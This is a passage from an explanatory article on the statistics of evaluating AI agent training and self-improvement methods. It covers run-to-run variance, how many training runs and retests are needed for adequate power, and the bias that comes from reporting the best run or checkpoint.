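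The researchers tried to train Holo3 to stop making this mistake. A second model, Claude, judged each of Holo3's steps and named the correct next action. The training update made Holo3 less likely to repeat steps that Claude had scored badly, and taught it to copy Claude's corrections where it was failing.

They trained five agents and tested each on 21 screens from fresh attempts where Claude had recommended a correction. The agents made the correction on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens, compared with 5% before training. In an earlier draft, they had reported no successes in 14 for this repair and concluded that training could not fix this kind of failure. The five new agents overturned that conclusion. Had they trained only one agent, they could have concluded either that the repair fails or that it works, depending on which agent they got.

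These percentages measure success on individual screens, not whole tasks. Claude chose the screens, supplied the training examples and defined the right answer. Sahu and Pandey tested three of their other repairs on whole tasks, graded from the website's database, and only one helped. With that repair, the agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts to send a LinkedIn invitation with a note, compared with 0 of 15 before. Not every repair was erratic across training runs. Teaching the agent to stop once it had placed an order worked on 97% of screens on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points across five runs.

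The seed explains little of the variation. Sahu and Pandey collected three separate sets of training data for each of three repairs and trained eight agents on each set. For the Indeed repair, differences between the data sets accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was variation between training runs that neither the data set nor the seed explained. Three data sets give only a rough estimate of these shares, but Sahu and Pandey also got 5% and then 86% when they trained the same configuration twice.

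Fixing the seed therefore doesn't make training repeatable, and *S* should count repetitions of the entire method. If the method includes collecting data, each repetition needs its own data. Sahu and Pandey found a standard deviation of 36 points with independent data, but only 18 when they drew subsets from a single batch. Three of the 10 agents trained on independent data fell below 10%, compared with none of the 24 trained on subsets.

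An average is a poor summary when some training runs work and others fail completely. Sahu and Pandey describe the results as having two peaks, although their test for this, based on ten runs, gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If 30% of training runs fail, three runs will include no failure 34% of the time, and five will include none 17% of the time. Testers should publish the score of every trained agent so that readers can see such failures.

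### How often one training run points the wrong way

Sahu and Pandey also estimated that comparing one training run per method would give a real gain of 7.7 points the wrong sign 33% to 44% of the time. They took the size of the gain from another paper's result for agents that operate phones, and the spread from their own experiments.

The higher figure assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. If one training run's score has standard deviation *s*, the difference between two runs' scores has standard deviation *s*√2. A true gain δ therefore appears as a loss with probability Φ(−δ/(s√2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This probability is 43% with *s* = 30 points, the round figure Sahu and Pandey give, and 44% with *s* = 35, the standard deviation they report for the five Indeed agents.

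The lower figure comes from resampling the observed scores. If we add 7.7 points to one of the five agents' scores and compare it with a score drawn from the same five, the improved agent loses in 8 of the 25 pairings, or 32%. The figure is lower because the three good agents score within 10 points of one another, so a 7.7-point gain is usually enough to win a comparison between them.

Both figures depend heavily on the spread.

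| Standard deviation between training runs | Wrong sign, 2-point gain | Wrong sign, 7.7-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 2 points | 24% | 0.3% |
| 4.4 points | 37% | 11% |
| 30 points | 48% | 43% |
| 35 points | 48% | 44% |

The risk for a 7.7-point gain is 11% with the spread in the Greek experiment, and negligible with the spreads of 1 or 2 points that other papers report. Sahu and Pandey measured one kind of correction on 21 similar screens. A benchmark average covers many different tasks, so its spread should be smaller unless a bad training run affects most of them at once. Sahu and Pandey could not retrain the phone agents, and they say that their estimate applies only where training varies as much as in their experiments, so it is not evidence that the published 7.7-point gain is doubtful. For gains of 2 points, however, a single training run of each method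 is unreliable even with an ordinary spread.

### Improving the software around a model

Some methods improve an agent without training its model. A language model proposes a change to the agent's prompt, stored notes or harness, and the method keeps the change if the agent's score rises. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran each of seven such methods from scratch, usually eight times for each model and benchmark. They completed 1,030 improvement runs and tested each finished agent 8 or 16 times.

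This design separates the two sources of variation. Differences between repeated tests of one finished agent give σ², the variance of a single run of the benchmark. The agents' average scores over *n* tests have variance τ² + σ²/n, so subtracting σ²/n leaves τ², the variance between improvement runs. The standard deviation σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points, and τ from 0 to 12.3.

The table shows how many improvement runs of each method a tester would need for 80% power. The last column assumes many tests of each finished agent, and the other columns assume only one.

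| Benchmark | 1.2-point gap | 3.4-point gap | 6.6-point gap | 3.4-point gap, many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

Zeng and colleagues took these gaps from nine papers on such methods. Across 171 comparisons, the proposed method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points, with the middle half between 1.2 and 6.6. None of the 171 results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one improvement run. On Terminal-Bench, doing one improvement run with each of four methods and testing each result once would identify the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

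The last column shows whether the budget should go to retesting or to more improvement runs. On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation comes from testing, so retesting each finished agent cuts the number of improvement runs needed from 23 to 3. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the improvement runs differ more, and nine are needed even with retesting. These figures use the median variance on each benchmark, so some methods need many more runs. One improvement run per method is never enough in practice, because it gives no estimate of τ.

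The separation of variances also applies to training model weights, as it does whenever a partly random process produces an agent and a tester then measures it. Retesting has the same benefit, because testing works the same way in both cases.

These run counts don't carry over to reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues studied only models with fixed weights and caution that reinforcement learning may behave differently. In their experiments, all improvement runs of a method began with the same agent and diverged as each round kept changes that had scored well by luck. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in small steps based on many attempts, without accepting or rejecting each step on a test score, so there is no reason to expect the same τ, and a team has to measure it for its own method. Detecting a 3.4-point gap would take 6 training runs per method if the total standard deviation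 were 2 points, and 27 if it were 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment.

### Choosing the best run, seed or checkpoint

The best of several scores is higher than their average even when they differ only by luck. If five scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the probability that all five are less than x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x)⁵, and the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The average excess is 0.85 standard deviations for three scores, 1.54 for ten, and 2.51 for a hundred.

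A researcher who trains five agents whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and reports only the best, can expect to overstate the method's average score by about 2.3 points. If the researcher trains the competing method only once, this overstatement alone looks like an improvement.

Some of the chosen agent's advantage may be real, since one training run can turn out better than another. If we test each of the same five agents once on the 200-task benchmark, where a single test run has a standard deviation of 2.35 points, their scores will have a standard deviation of 3.1 points and the best will exceed the average by 3.6. We would expect that agent to keep only 1.5 points of its lead on fresh trials, because 42% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between the agents. A sixth agent trained by the same method would have no expected lead.

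Fresh trials of the chosen agent give an unbiased estimate of how good that agent is, which is enough for deciding whether to deploy it. To support a claim about the training method, the researcher has to average over all the training runs. If the method is to train five agents and keep the best, the researcher has to repeat that whole procedure, score each chosen agent on trials that weren't used to choose it, and let the competing method train five agents and keep the best too.

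Checkpoints of one training run present the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about small-scale reinforcement learning, describes a search agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two tests with about 36 questions each, but 55.6% and 35.0% with 500 questions per test. Neighbouring checkpoints are often nearly the same agent, so most of the best one's lead may be luck. Averaging over them, as Wang did in the SWE-bench comparison, avoids selecting the best one. Verma also warns against using variation between checkpoints as a substitute for variation between training runs.

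Choosing a checkpoint can still be worthwhile if the final test is separate. *ParetoRSI-Gym* selected checkpoints by their scores on proxy tests, then measured them on other benchmarks. For the models that Claude Code trained, the selected checkpoints averaged 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the final checkpoints in each of the five subjects.

Repeated selection can add up to a large false gain. Zeng and colleagues retested every intermediate agent from 16 improvement runs on Terminal-Bench. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points according to the methods' own scores, but with eight new trials per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. In a separate experiment, a single trial identified the better of two candidate changes 49.7% of the time.

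Their evidence that good candidates exist needs a similar correction for luck. The best of 100 proposed sets of instructions had a success rate of 57.5% over 160 trials, 8.3 points above the average. If half the variance in outcomes is trial noise, each success rate has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the best of 100 equally good candidates would appear about 7 points above average by chance. Fresh trials of the winner would show how much of its lead is real. Their other measure, which picks the best candidate for each task, corrects for luck and still shows a 3.3-point advantage.

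Summary tables can also contain results selected as the best of several. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, had four coding agents try to improve published scientific models, and reported the best agent's result on each of 20 benchmarks. All 20 results were improvements, but the smallest were between 1% and 2%. If each agent's result varied by 1.5% around no change, the best of four would show an average improvement of about 1.5%. This effect is far too small to explain the large improvements, which reach 64%. Zhong and colleagues also decline to rank the agents by their average results, because long runs vary too much.

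### When several training runs cost too much

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) answers "No" to a standard checklist question about error bars because training with several seeds would have cost too much. This is a serious objection. Verma calculates that if the standard deviation between training runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain about 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed 11 runs of each version to detect their largest effect with 90% power, and could not afford them.

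One option is to repeat the experiment on a smaller model, which can show whether a gain appears consistently. *Correctness vs Efficiency* found the same trade-off at 7 and 32 billion parameters, with three seeds at each size. But the spread between runs may differ between models. Sahu and Pandey repeated two of their repairs on Fara, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a simpler training update. Teaching it to stop was again more reliable than teaching it to click, but its click rate averaged 81% with a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 53% and 35 points for Holo3. A team that used Fara's spread to plan the Holo3 experiment would have run about a sixth of the training runs it needed.

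Starting every training run from the same partly trained checkpoint saves money because the team repeats only the last stage. But the result then applies only to that stage and that checkpoint. The experiment can't show whether the method would affect another checkpoint differently.

A team can also use pairing here by training both methods on the same data sets and taking the difference for each set. For the Indeed repair, where the data accounted for 48% of the variance, this would almost halve the number of training runs needed if a good data set helped both methods equally.

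Teams that have already trained many versions of a model may be able to reuse them to evaluate a training method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had 15 independently trained versions, some with a second training phase and some without. No comparison between two individual versions was trustworthy, but the two groups differed by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008).

A less variable training setup would also reduce the number of runs needed. Verma found that training with 4-bit numbers had about a third of the spread of training with 16-bit numbers, which cut the estimated number of runs from 56 to about 7. But the result would then apply to 4-bit training, and the gain might differ at 16 bits.

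Detecting a large effect takes few training runs. Sahu and Pandey calculate that five or fewer are enough to show that a repair has any effect, but that it would take about 46 runs of each to distinguish two of their erratic repairs that differ by 18 points. Having very few runs limits how much evidence even a clean result can provide. If all three agents trained by a new method outscore all three trained by the old one, the ordering alone gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four agents per method, the same pattern gives 0.03.

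A team that can train only once can still make the narrower claim that one trained model outperforms another. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) uses single training runs, again because of cost, and gives paired bootstrap intervals for its main comparisons, which can support such a claim. That is enough for a company deciding which of two finished agents to deploy.
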